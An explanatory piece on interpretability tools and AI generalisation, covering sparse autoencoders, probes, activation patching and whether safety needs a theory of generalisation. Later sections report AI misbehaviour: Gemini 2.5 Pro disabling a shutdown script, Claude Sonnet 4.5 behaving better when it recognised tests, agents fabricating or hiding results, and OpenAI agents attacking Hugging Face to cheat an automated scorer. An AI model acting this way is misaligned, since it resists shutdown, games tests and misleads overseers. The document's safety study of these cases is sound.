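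Mathematicians have written a short program for each problem that calculates the answer from its inputs, so the organisers can produce many altered versions. Some changes reword the problem, rename its variables, or add typing errors or irrelevant details. Others remove a necessary assumption, so the correct response is to recognise that the problem has no solution. Rewording one problem lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and typing errors in another lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. Because the organisers selected these examples, the results don't show how often such changes lower strong models' accuracy.

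The plan is to use 150 problems for training and 30 unpublished ones for testing. With at least eight models, this gives about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. Entrants can use weights, activations, output probabilities or any other statistics, and the method with the most correct predictions wins.

Before opening the competition, Štefánik and colleagues tried two simple methods on a model with eight billion weights. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A probe on the activations at the end of the problem was right up to 58% of the time, and a classifier based on signs of the model's confidence as it reasoned was right up to 69% of the time. These results varied by about 8 and 10 percentage points between subsets of the data, so the gap between them isn't firmly established, but they don't suggest that a simple probe can beat confidence on this task.

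A high score in the competition wouldn't necessarily show that a method had found a robust way of reasoning. An earlier outline on the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website paired each problem with one of two models, one robust and one not, so a method could have succeeded just by recognising the model. The later plan makes this harder by labelling each combination of problem, model and change separately. But all the types of model in the test set will also appear in the public data, so a method could still learn which models tend to be fragile.

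In the bracket experiments, training settings were the best predictor until the researchers tested networks with unfamiliar settings. Testing the competition's winning methods on models absent from the public data would show whether they have the same weakness. The organisers plan to present the results at a workshop in December 2026.

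## Limits of current interpretability tools

Each experiment in the last section used a tool to read or alter a network's activations. A developer who wants to rely on such a tool in a new setting has to know whether it still works there. This is a second generalisation problem, because researchers also train or check many of these tools on data with its own distribution.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

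Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for better units to describe a network with. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most popular way of finding them. It turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of directions, one for each entry in the list. If x̂ is the rebuilt vector, training minimises the average over a large collection of text of

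|x − x̂|² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises every entry that isn't zero, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Researchers then label each entry by looking at the texts that activate it most, or have a language model do this.

The formula has no term for what the network does with x. Researchers hope that the shortest descriptions will use the network's own concepts, but this can fail even in simple cases. Suppose that the activation for the word "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for words that start with S and one for the word itself. Using a separate entry for each direction gives a penalty of 2λ. A single entry that points halfway between them rebuilds the vector equally well, with a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the merged entry, and the entry for words that start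 with S does not activate on "short". Barez and colleagues describe this problem, called feature absorption, and point out that it makes a feature an unreliable detector of its concept.

### Detecting harmful requests

*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested whether SAEs help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts to Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training prompts included harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get past a model's safety training. They also included prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text. The 3,850 new prompts came from other sources and used different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, such as listing synonyms.

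The team compared an ordinary linear probe, which used all the activations, with probes that used only a few SAE features. The linear probe transferred better, with an AUROC above 0.999 on new prompts. Probes with about 20 SAE features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team had expected the SAE probes to transfer better, because a probe with few features to choose from should be less likely to pick up accidental cues.

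Training linear probes on the SAE's reconstructed activations instead of the real ones lowered the AUROC by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on new ones, about 27 times as much. The SAE had lost information that mattered little for familiar prompts but much more for new ones.

Smith and colleagues could not tell why the SAE probes did worse than the linear probe. The SAE may have missed the relevant directions, or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts. The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs, because the linear probe benefited from a correction the team made after inspecting SAE features. They had noticed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and they removed this cue before training either kind of probe. Without that correction, the linear probe would presumably have learned the cue.

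### A feature that didn't speak French

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a named athlete plays basketball. They tested whether adding SAE probes to the options would help a practitioner who tries five standard kinds of probe and keeps whichever does best on validation data. Under ordinary conditions, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and average performance on the test data would have fallen slightly. SAE probes also did not help when training data were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other.

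One study changed the test inputs for eight tasks, for instance by translating them or by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes often transferred worse than logistic regression, a standard linear probe. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single SAE feature labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French ones. It did not respond to the French phrase. The label was accurate for the English text, so testing more English examples would not have revealed the failure in French.

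Accidental cues explained little of the failure, which came mainly from relevant features that did not transfer. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank the features by relevance and dropped the least relevant, but scores on two of the changed tasks rose by only 0.02 and 0.05, far less than they had fallen under the shift.

Linear probes don't always transfer well, though. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) trained probes to detect whether a model treats a question as answerable, then tested them on four other datasets. Ordinary probes beat SAE features within a dataset, but transfer varied widely for both. DeepMind's near-perfect result may therefore depend as much on its task as on the probes.

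Goodfire, a commercial developer of interpretability tools, argues that such tests underestimate SAEs because they mostly use clean labels and data that hardly shift. That is a reasonable complaint about testing in general, but DeepMind and Kantamneni et al. both tested SAEs on shifted data.

### Different dictionaries for one network

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed. They then paired the features of the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner was at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared. For a larger SAE with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

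Among nine sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with different random seeds, about 35% of the features in an average SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. A researcher who trains one SAE and finds no feature for deception therefore can't conclude that the network doesn't represent deception. According to Barez and colleagues, frequent features with clear meanings tend to be stable, while rare ones and those specific to a context vary. This variation is a problem for researchers studying unusual situations.

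The text used to train an SAE also matters. In an early, small-scale study, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained one SAE on web text and another on conversations, both for the same layer of a small chat model. They tried to rebuild the model's refusal direction, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless instructions, from each SAE's features. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 features to approximate this direction better than one feature from the chat SAE did.

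General quality measures barely revealed this. On chat data, the web-text SAE explained 75% of the variation in activations and the chat SAE explained 81%. Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for an SAE to learn a feature for them. They also found that an SAE trained on the base model with chat data did better than one trained on the chat model with web text, so in this case the data mattered more than the model.

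### Looking for concepts nobody has named

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept the negative results but argue that they come from using SAEs for the wrong task. In all of them, researchers chose a concept and then tried to detect it, steer with it or remove it. With labelled examples of a concept, researchers can train a probe directly, and using an SAE instead only loses information. An SAE is more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. For example, researchers have used them to find which properties of a headline predict how many readers click on it.

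This defence is relevant here because the hardest failures to predict are those nobody has thought of. Someone studying the model trained on old bird names might have got the idea of "the nineteenth century" from an SAE, if its dictionary had a feature for it and one of the texts they tried activated that feature. But simpler methods can also lead to discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed through SAE features that the AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They later found that they could have reached the same conclusion by looking at the words that most activated an ordinary probe.

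In an exchange about the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks made a different objection, that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that transfer better. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, which he had seen no strong reason to expect. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding to decide which features a probe may use. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that such a large gap suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

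Another participant pointed out that the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the one in the researchers' labels. If so, an SAE that captured the model's concept perfectly would do badly on the labels. In this participant's view, it would be better to test whether SAEs can predict what the model does next, such as whether it will refuse. This would also test more directly whether SAEs help predict behaviour.

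Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable when developers know about a misleading cue but have no data that separate it from the intended one. He and his colleagues used SAE features to remove gender information from a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks said this made him less confident that the SAE method would succeed on harder cases, although he still thought the argument for it was sound.

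### What newer variants have changed

Newer SAEs fix some known defects. The original penalty makes feature values too small. If a single feature should have a value of 5, training minimises (5 − z)² + λz, so z comes out as 5 − λ/2 instead. Top-k SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest feature values. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and set any value below it to zero. Smith and colleagues thought Matryoshka SAEs, introduced in late 2024, had made substantial progress on feature absorption.

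These changes have helped less with practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend in probing performance that was not statistically significant. Barez and colleagues likewise say that SAEs that reconstruct activations more accurately don't reliably perform better in use. Some improvements also have drawbacks. Paulo and Belrose found that top-k SAEs depended more on the random seed than the older kind, even at the same sparsity.

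### Probes and steering vectors

A linear probe, which computes a sum of activations multiplied by learned weights, can fail in a new setting even when the model still represents the concept in the same way. Suppose that one activation is h₁ = s + t, where s is 1 for a harmful request and 0 otherwise, and t measures how violent the topic is. Another activation is h₂ = t, so a probe that computes h₁ − h₂ gets s exactly right. If the topic affects h₂ only half as much in another language, a harmless request in that language with t = 2 gets a score of 2 − 1 = 1, the same as a harmful request in the original language. The probe fails because it relied on a relation between the two activations that held only in the original language.

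The example also shows why a good probe can make a poor steering vector. Adding the probe's direction to the activations would raise h₁ and lower h₂, which would change how the model represents the topic as well as the intent. In the exchange about the DeepMind results, one commenter reported that steering had worked better with the difference between two groups' average activations than with a probe's direction. Developers compute persona vectors by taking such a difference.

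Daniel Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors systematically in 2024 and found that their effect varied greatly between prompts, even within the distribution used to make the vector. For some behaviours, the vector pushed many individual prompts the wrong way. Part of the effect sometimes came from accidental features of the training examples, such as which letter marked the chosen option in a multiple-choice question. Vectors often transferred to reworded prompts, but for several behaviours they failed after reasonable changes to the prompt. The effect on a new prompt can therefore be hard to predict even when the average effect is strong. Lee and colleagues cite this result as a reason to doubt that developers can yet use steering to debug models.

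*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted directions for several kinds of refusal and non-compliance. These pointed in different directions, as one would expect if the model handled each kind separately. But steering with any of them had much the same effect: as the strength increased, the model refused more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. It would therefore have been wrong to predict from the geometry alone that each vector would control its own kind of refusal. The effects may be similar because the directions share a component that later layers respond to, while the differences between them have little effect.

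### Patching a path the network doesn't use

Activation patching, also called interchange intervention and described earlier, copies activations from one run of a network into another. If the output changes as expected, researchers conclude that they have found where the network stores the relevant information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov et al., 2023) shows that this conclusion can be wrong when researchers copy a single direction instead of whole units.

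A network with three hidden units, similar to their own example, shows how. It has two inputs, x and u, and u is 0 in all the familiar data. The hidden units are

h₁ = x, h₂ = u, h₃ = x,

and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. On familiar data the output is simply x, and the information travels through h₃. The first unit also contains x, but the output ignores it.

Suppose a researcher patches the direction that points equally along h₁ and h₂, copying from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The hidden units start at (1, 0, 1) in the x = 1 run and (5, 0, 5) in the x = 5 run. The runs differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂, so the patch adds 2, half the difference in h₁, to both h₁ and h₂, giving (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if x itself had been changed to 5. This happens because the patch uses information from h₁, which has no effect on the output, to switch on h₂, which is normally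 silent. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the network stores x in this direction.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in a real language model, both when it named one of two characters and when it recalled facts. They recommended further checks that the direction belongs to the path the network normally uses, but did not conclude that patching is useless.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, some of whom had developed the method for finding such directions, replied in 2024. They argued that reasonable explanations can also meet Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion, so the proposed check would reject some good ones. They also attributed the examples in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions. The two groups agree on the arithmetic but disagree about when a path counts as one the network does not normally use.

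The silent path matters in either case to someone studying new inputs. The patched state (3, 2, 1) never occurs on familiar data, because h₂ is always 0 there. Patching therefore introduces a small distribution shift, and its result may describe how the network behaves in an artificial state. But if new inputs set u to 1, the output rises by 2, so the "illusory" path could account for the new behaviour even though it doesn't explain the familiar behaviour.

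### Simplified models

Researchers often study a simplified version of a network because the full one is too complicated. A common way to simplify is to keep only the directions along which the activations vary most. In the network above, h₂ never varies on familiar data, so this method would remove it first. The simplified network computes x, which is right on every familiar input and wrong by 2u on any other.

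In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Dan Friedman and colleagues tested whether simplified versions of trained transformers behave like the originals on new inputs. They trained models on tasks that included matching brackets and completing computer code, then simplified them by reducing dimensions or grouping similar activations. The simplified versions matched the originals more closely on familiar inputs than on new ones. In some cases the simplified version failed on new inputs that the original handled. In others it did better than the original, so a researcher who relied on it would have wrongly expected the network to generalise.

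The most ambitious simplifications of language models now use cross-layer transcoders. These resemble SAEs, but they are trained to imitate the network's calculations rather than describe its activations. Each transformer layer contains an attention step and an MLP, which processes each position separately. A cross-layer transcoder replaces all the MLPs with a sparse set of features, each of which can affect every later layer. Barez and colleagues report that when a transcoder replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about 50% of prompts.

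Researchers can make the simplified model match the original exactly on a single prompt by fixing the attention patterns at their values from the original run and adding a correction at each layer for whatever the features miss. Because the corrections force this match, it is not evidence that the models will agree on other prompts. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have mostly measured a transcoder's accuracy on short sequences from its training data, and have not adequately tested it on data from a different distribution.

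### Putting activations into words

A newer approach is to train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. In LatentQA, one of the methods that Barez and colleagues cover, researchers insert the activations into a second model and fine-tune it to answer in ordinary language. Adam Karvonen and colleagues call such a model an activation oracle. They reported in late 2025 that theirs could sometimes reveal what a model had learned in fine-tuning, even when the prompt did not mention it. This could help with discovery because researchers can ask open questions instead of choosing a direction in advance.

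The answers are hard to check. Activations contain much information about the prompt, so the second model may work out what the prompt was about and guess the rest. Millicent Li and colleagues tested this in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) and found that methods could do well on existing tests without access to the first model's internals, and that the descriptions often reflected what the second model already knew. The second model can also give a fluent but wrong answer when the activations are unlike any it was trained on, and the answer may contain no sign of the error. Some of a network's concepts may also have no good description in words, a possibility that Barez and colleagues take seriously.

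Other methods produce single words. The logit lens applies a network's last step to activations from an earlier layer to show what the network would predict if it stopped there. Barez and colleagues group a 2026 method by Gurnee and colleagues with such lenses because people also read its results as word probabilities.

Like counterfactual simulation, both kinds of tool need a prompt that someone has already run. They might explain an odd answer or warn about it, but they don't cover prompts that nobody has written.

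### Which limits better engineering could remove

Barez and colleagues call the main weaknesses of mechanistic analysis "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". This is clearly true of the computation required. Training transcoders for Gemma 2 9B took about 3,844 H100 GPU-hours, and their number of weights grows roughly with the square of the network's depth, but faster hardware and better algorithms should help. Researchers can also train SAEs on more varied text, test probes in more languages and report how many features survive a change of random seed. These improvements make the tools more reliable in settings that researchers have thought to include.

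It is less clear whether engineering can make the features unique. If many dictionaries rebuild the activations equally well, better training may only find one of them faster. One way round this is to change the network instead of the tool. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2026 that fine-tunes a language model together with its SAE and keeps the feature directions close to perpendicular, so that each activation has only one description in terms of those features. However, the result explains the altered model, so a developer would have to use that model in place of the original.

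However good the tool, a network's activations and outputs on familiar inputs may not determine what it does on new ones, as with the tiny network that had two explanations. The weights can provide the missing information. Anyone who reads the weights of the three-unit network can see that its output is x + 2u for every input, including untested ones.

Reading the weights of a large network is much harder, partly for mathematical reasons. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking whether any input can make a ReLU network break a simple rule is NP-complete, so every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case. Trained networks may be far easier to check than the worst case, as the small transformers with compact proofs were, but researchers had to find the structure in those transformers before they could write short proofs.

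## Does understanding a model's behaviour require a theory of generalisation?

A developer who can't interpret a large model's weights can still test the model, monitor it and restrict what it can access. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that these measures won't be enough to make advanced AI systems safe. They think safety requires a theory of how training data shape a network's internals and how those internals determine its behaviour in new settings.

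### The argument for necessity

Developers mostly make models behave as intended by choosing what to train them on. The data affect later behaviour only through the internal structure that training produces. Networks with different structures can pass the same tests and behave differently elsewhere. People will use a general-purpose model in situations that no test covered. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that nobody can be confident about such a model without understanding how data shape its structure and how that structure shapes its behaviour.

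They also cite findings that further training can easily undo a model's safety training, which suggests that safety training changes the model only superficially. If so, a new setting might disrupt the model's good behaviour but leave its abilities intact. Similarly, the CoinRun agents still avoided obstacles skilfully when they ignored the coin.

A theory of generalisation is necessary if nobody can get adequate assurance about a model's behaviour without it, helpful if it makes predictions better or easier to make, and sufficient if it provides that assurance by itself. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that a theory is necessary, which is a much stronger claim than that it would help.

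The premise that data act only through internal structure is almost true by definition, because a finished network retains nothing of its training except its weights. But people can often predict an effect without understanding the steps that lead to it. Aspirin relieves pain only through the body's chemistry, yet doctors prescribed it successfully for about seventy years before John Vane explained how it worked in 1971, because new patients responded much like earlier ones.

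There is good evidence that different structures can pass the same tests. The bracket networks, for example, did so but followed different rules on new strings. It is less clear how much large models differ in practice. Hoogland (2025) says in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* that different architectures trained on the same data often learn very similar representations. If so, experience with one model may be a fairly good guide to the next, though two models with similar representations could still differ in some rare behaviour.

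Any widely used chatbot will meet situations that its developer hasn't tested, but the developer can reduce the risk without predicting what the model will do. A bank can limit how much each cashier may withdraw without a theory of the cashiers' psychology. Similarly, a developer can deny a model access to important systems or have people approve its actions. This approach depends on the restrictions holding, which becomes harder to guarantee as models get better at finding ways round them.

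The argument establishes that any prediction about an untested setting needs an assumption connecting that setting to the tested ones, and the no-free-lunch theorems support this conclusion. But the assumption can be much simpler than a mathematical theory of data, structure and generalisation.

### Steam engines and thermodynamics

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare AI to the steam engine, which engineers first improved by trial and error. As they moved to higher pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led governments to investigate, and a deeper theory of heat became necessary for safety. Hoogland describes a boiler explosion that killed ten people on a steam packet at Norwich in 1817. A committee of the House of Commons then recommended safety valves, pressure tests and wrought iron instead of cast iron, decades before the theory was developed.

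This history fits the claim of necessity less well than it first appears to, because the committee's remedies did not depend on thermodynamics. A safety valve opens at a set pressure whatever made the pressure rise. Thermodynamics explains how much work an engine can get from heat, whereas a boiler bursts when the stress in its walls exceeds their strength. For a thin-walled cylinder,

stress = pressure × radius / wall thickness.

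If a boiler's radius is 50 centimetres and its wall is 1 centimetre thick, the stress in the wall is 50 times the pressure. Doubling the pressure doubles the stress, so an engineer who has tested a sound boiler at twice its working pressure can expect it to hold at every lower pressure. This modest theory of generalisation lets one test cover many untested conditions, though the engineer has to repeat the test if the boiler rusts.

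Developers of language models have no comparable quantity to measure. Passing a hard test doesn't guarantee that a model will pass easier ones, since a model that solves a difficult mathematical problem may still fail at simple arithmetic. The comparison with boilers suggests that a theory could be very useful even if it only identified what to measure and whether risk rises or falls with it.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also mention nuclear reactors, which are a better example of theory being necessary. Burst boilers caused terrible accidents, but engineers could learn from them. Nobody would want to find the limits of a large reactor by exceeding them. Trial and error works best when the first failure is small enough to learn from. Whether AI is more like a boiler or a reactor depends on how bad the first serious failure would be, which we can't determine from the history of engines.

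### Have experiments been enough so far?

One objection, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues discuss, is that developers built today's models with almost no theory of how structure affects generalisation. Fine-tuning on examples of good answers has also worked surprisingly well. Researchers can find remedies by experiment before anyone agrees on an explanation, as when a small amount of good data almost removed emergent misalignment. If these methods keep improving along with the models, developers may never need such a theory.

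Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that methods that work under normal conditions may fail as AI systems bring about unfamiliar ones. It has also become harder to say that current methods are enough. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, a May 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by fabricating results or trying to hide what they had done.

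A list of incidents doesn't show how often they occur, and better security or more careful training might have prevented many of them. The list is evidence that present methods are inadequate, but not that only a theory could improve them. The empirical approach is weaker against failures that developers don't notice, or that do too much damage before anyone can correct them.

### Models too complex to explain

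In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that it may be impossible to explain a large model one mechanism at a time. They compare large models to the weather and the brain, which consist of huge numbers of weakly interacting parts. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by following individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision one neuron at a time.

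They also argue that a short explanation of a large model has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The model's weights take up terabytes, but a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph captured everything the model did, developers could probably replace the model with something far smaller.

This is a strong argument against a short explanation of everything a model does, but people may only need to explain one property. If a network's last step maps every number into the range from 0 to 1, that one fact explains why its output never exceeds 1, however many weights the network has. Most properties that matter for safety don't follow from a single step. To show that a model would never help with a fraud, someone would have to rule out every mechanism that could lead it to do so.

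Hendrycks and Hiscott support their case with a list of disappointing results, some of which were failures of generalisation. In 2021 researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron in BERT, but the pattern vanished with a different dataset. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding which components of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, were involved in one task. These components explained less of the model's behaviour when the format of the task changed slightly.

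Hendrycks and Hiscott are too harsh in describing the returns on interpretability as "roughly nonexistent". In experiments on Llama 3, for example, known mechanisms often predicted the model's mistakes on altered prompts better than its own confidence did. But those tasks were narrow, so the results don't refute the broader worry about complexity.

Their alternative, representation engineering, starts with patterns of activity across many neurons. They report using it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. A developer can use it without tracing every mechanism, but still has to know where its effects will hold. Steering vectors, which also act on these patterns, can have very different effects on different prompts.

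Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues respond to the objection of intractability by citing the interpretable structure that researchers have found in large models using sparse autoencoders. They also suggest that larger models could be easier to interpret if they converge on simpler shared structures. But they concede that the level of understanding that safety requires may be unattainable.

Even if nobody can develop such a theory, the claim that assurance requires one could still be true. People would then have to do without that assurance, and it would be sensible to limit what they let the models do. Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection also applies mainly to detailed accounts of mechanisms. A theory of training might work at a higher level, as learning mechanics is meant to, much as gas laws describe the behaviour of a gas without tracking each molecule.

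### Useful results or full understanding

Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue for more limited goals in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their team has stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, partly because its results with sparse autoencoders were disappointing. It now chooses measurable "proxy tasks" on current models to stand in for problems expected with future ones, and tries the simplest methods first.

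In one of their examples, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through mathematical problems and sometimes disabled a shutdown script after learning that it would be shut down before it had finished. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

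They found an explanation and confirmed a prediction from it without examining the network's activations. But the prediction concerned a clearer prompt in the same situation, so confirming it doesn't show that another model, or the same model facing a different conflict between instructions, would behave well.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal of fully understanding networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can leave a programmer with many false assumptions, whereas a real debugger shows what the program is doing. He also argues that the better researchers understand why a safety method works, the more likely it is to keep working on future models, or at least to give some warning before it fails.

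Gao cites progress on small models as evidence that this is feasible. A 2022 account of how a model names one of two characters involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, they did this by training new models designed to have few connections, and Gao acknowledges that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised.

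A commenter replied that full understanding is unattainable, because answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model changes the answer. The commenter still supported most of the research Gao describes and thought much of it was more likely to apply to very different future systems. The disagreement is therefore partly about what to call the goal.

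The choice of goal still affects which research people do. A commenter on the pragmatic post objected that neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted how his theory would change the world, so demanding early practical results might exclude the most important work. Nanda and colleagues accept that some people should do open-ended research, but think the field already has too much of it. The measurable tasks they insist on are a good way to catch explanations that only seem convincing. But success on today's models is useful evidence about future ones only if the result carries over, and Gao is right that understanding why a method works would help people judge whether it will.

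### A theory of data

Alternatively, researchers may need a theory of data more than a theory of networks. Hoogland points out that the same architecture becomes a completely different model when trained on different data, and that developers use the same methods to improve abilities and to instil values. For example, learning to predict the next word gives a model general knowledge when it trains on internet text, and teaches it to refuse dangerous requests when it trains on suitable examples.

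The insecure-code experiment supports this emphasis. When the users in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same programs no longer made the model broadly misaligned. Predicting this result would have required knowing what the data implied about the assistant, which a general theory of gradient descent wouldn't have supplied.

But data alone can't determine what a network learns. Li and colleagues' bracket networks learned different rules when only their starting weights or the order of the examples changed. In subliminal learning, the same number sequences passed on a trait only when the teacher and student came from the same base model. A theory of data would have to describe how a particular kind of network responds to the data, so it couldn't replace a theory of training.

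Reinforcement learning makes the two even harder to separate, because an agent's actions affect what it encounters next and so help to determine the network's training data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call this a further challenge for their programme, and it matters more as developers use more reinforcement learning.

### Forecasting success from demands and abilities

Merely predicting behaviour might not require any of these theories. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) predict whether a model will answer a question correctly by comparing what the question demands with what the model can do.

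The researchers defined 18 scales for the demands of a question, such as logical reasoning, specialised knowledge and the amount of work involved. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more, with a written description and examples for each level. A language model used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and the researchers tested 15 models on the same questions.

A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To keep other difficulties from distorting the estimate, the researchers measured success at each level only on questions whose other demands were no higher. Suppose a model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(d − a)), where d is the demand and a is the model's ability. A model with an ability of 4 would succeed 88% of the time at level 2, 50% at level 4 and 12% at level 6.

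The forecasts came from a separate classifier trained for each model. Its inputs were the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.84 on familiar kinds of questions, 0.81 when whole tasks were left out of training and 0.75 when whole benchmarks were left out.

A language model fine-tuned to make the same forecasts from the text of the questions also scored 0.84 in familiar conditions. Its score fell to 0.79 on new tasks, and it did much worse on new benchmarks. The simpler classifier was probably less able to rely on accidental features of the text. The classifier's probabilities also stayed fairly accurate, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks.

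These results are strong evidence against the claim that people need a theory of generalisation to predict anything useful about new tasks. The method needs neither the model's weights nor its training data, and the ratings can partly explain a failure. For example, if a question requires level 4 reasoning and the model's reasoning ability is level 2, that gap is a plausible cause.

The accuracy still fell as the questions became less familiar, especially for models that write out their reasoning. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the fall to combinations of demands that were missing from the training questions. They expect more varied questions to restore the accuracy, but they haven't shown this. The method also requires each model's results on thousands of questions, so a developer can't use it to predict how a model will turn out before training it.

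More importantly, the scales measure whether a model can do something, and many worries concern what it will choose to do. The CoinRun agents could reach the coin but usually ignored it. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by a co-author of the scales paper, describes extending the scales to propensities, meaning what a model tends to do, as future work.

### Models that recognise tests

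Measuring propensities is particularly difficult if a model can tell when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use, so its test results become poor evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it classifies a situation as a test, but misbehaves 8% of the time when it doesn't. It correctly classifies 99% of tests and misclassifies 1% of ordinary requests as tests. Its misbehaviour rate is 0.08% in tests and about 7.9% in ordinary use, roughly a hundred times as high. Running a million more tests of the same kind would measure the 0.08% more precisely but wouldn't reveal the rate in ordinary use.

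This is a distribution shift in which the important difference is whether the model is being tested. It can happen without any intent to deceive. If most of the model's safety training used artificial-looking prompts, it could have learned to behave well mainly on such prompts, much as a bird classifier can learn to rely on water in the background.

Nanda and colleagues report that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising the tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

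The rate in ordinary use may not be 8%. The method only partially suppressed evaluation awareness, and the vector might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, which could have caused some of the bad answers. Nanda and colleagues don't think that happened here, but they say researchers should check for it. They also regard current alignment tests as highly contrived.

The case shows that access to a model's internals can reveal a problem that ordinary tests miss. It doesn't support the claim that a full theory is necessary, because the researchers made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood little else about the model's internal workings. One alternative is to make tests indistinguishable from ordinary use, but this is hard to do without a lot of work because models can often recognise text written by another language model.

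### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident at OpenAI shows that an explanation can be convincing after an event even if nobody could have used it to predict the event. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' records and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

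According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the agents faced some impossible problems, found ways to cheat and then tried to get an automated scorer to accept their cheating. Their attack became part of their research into the scorer. The records pointed to this motive rather than the one given in the first public accounts, which was that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that within four hours the agents had found a cheat that worked on every problem, so they had little need for stolen solutions.

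This is a better explanation because it leads us to expect different behaviour. Agents that only wanted answers should lose interest once they had another way to get through the test, while agents that wanted to satisfy the scorer might keep looking for information about it. A developer who learns this from the records can make the scorer more reliable, remove impossible problems and watch for similar behaviour in other evaluations.

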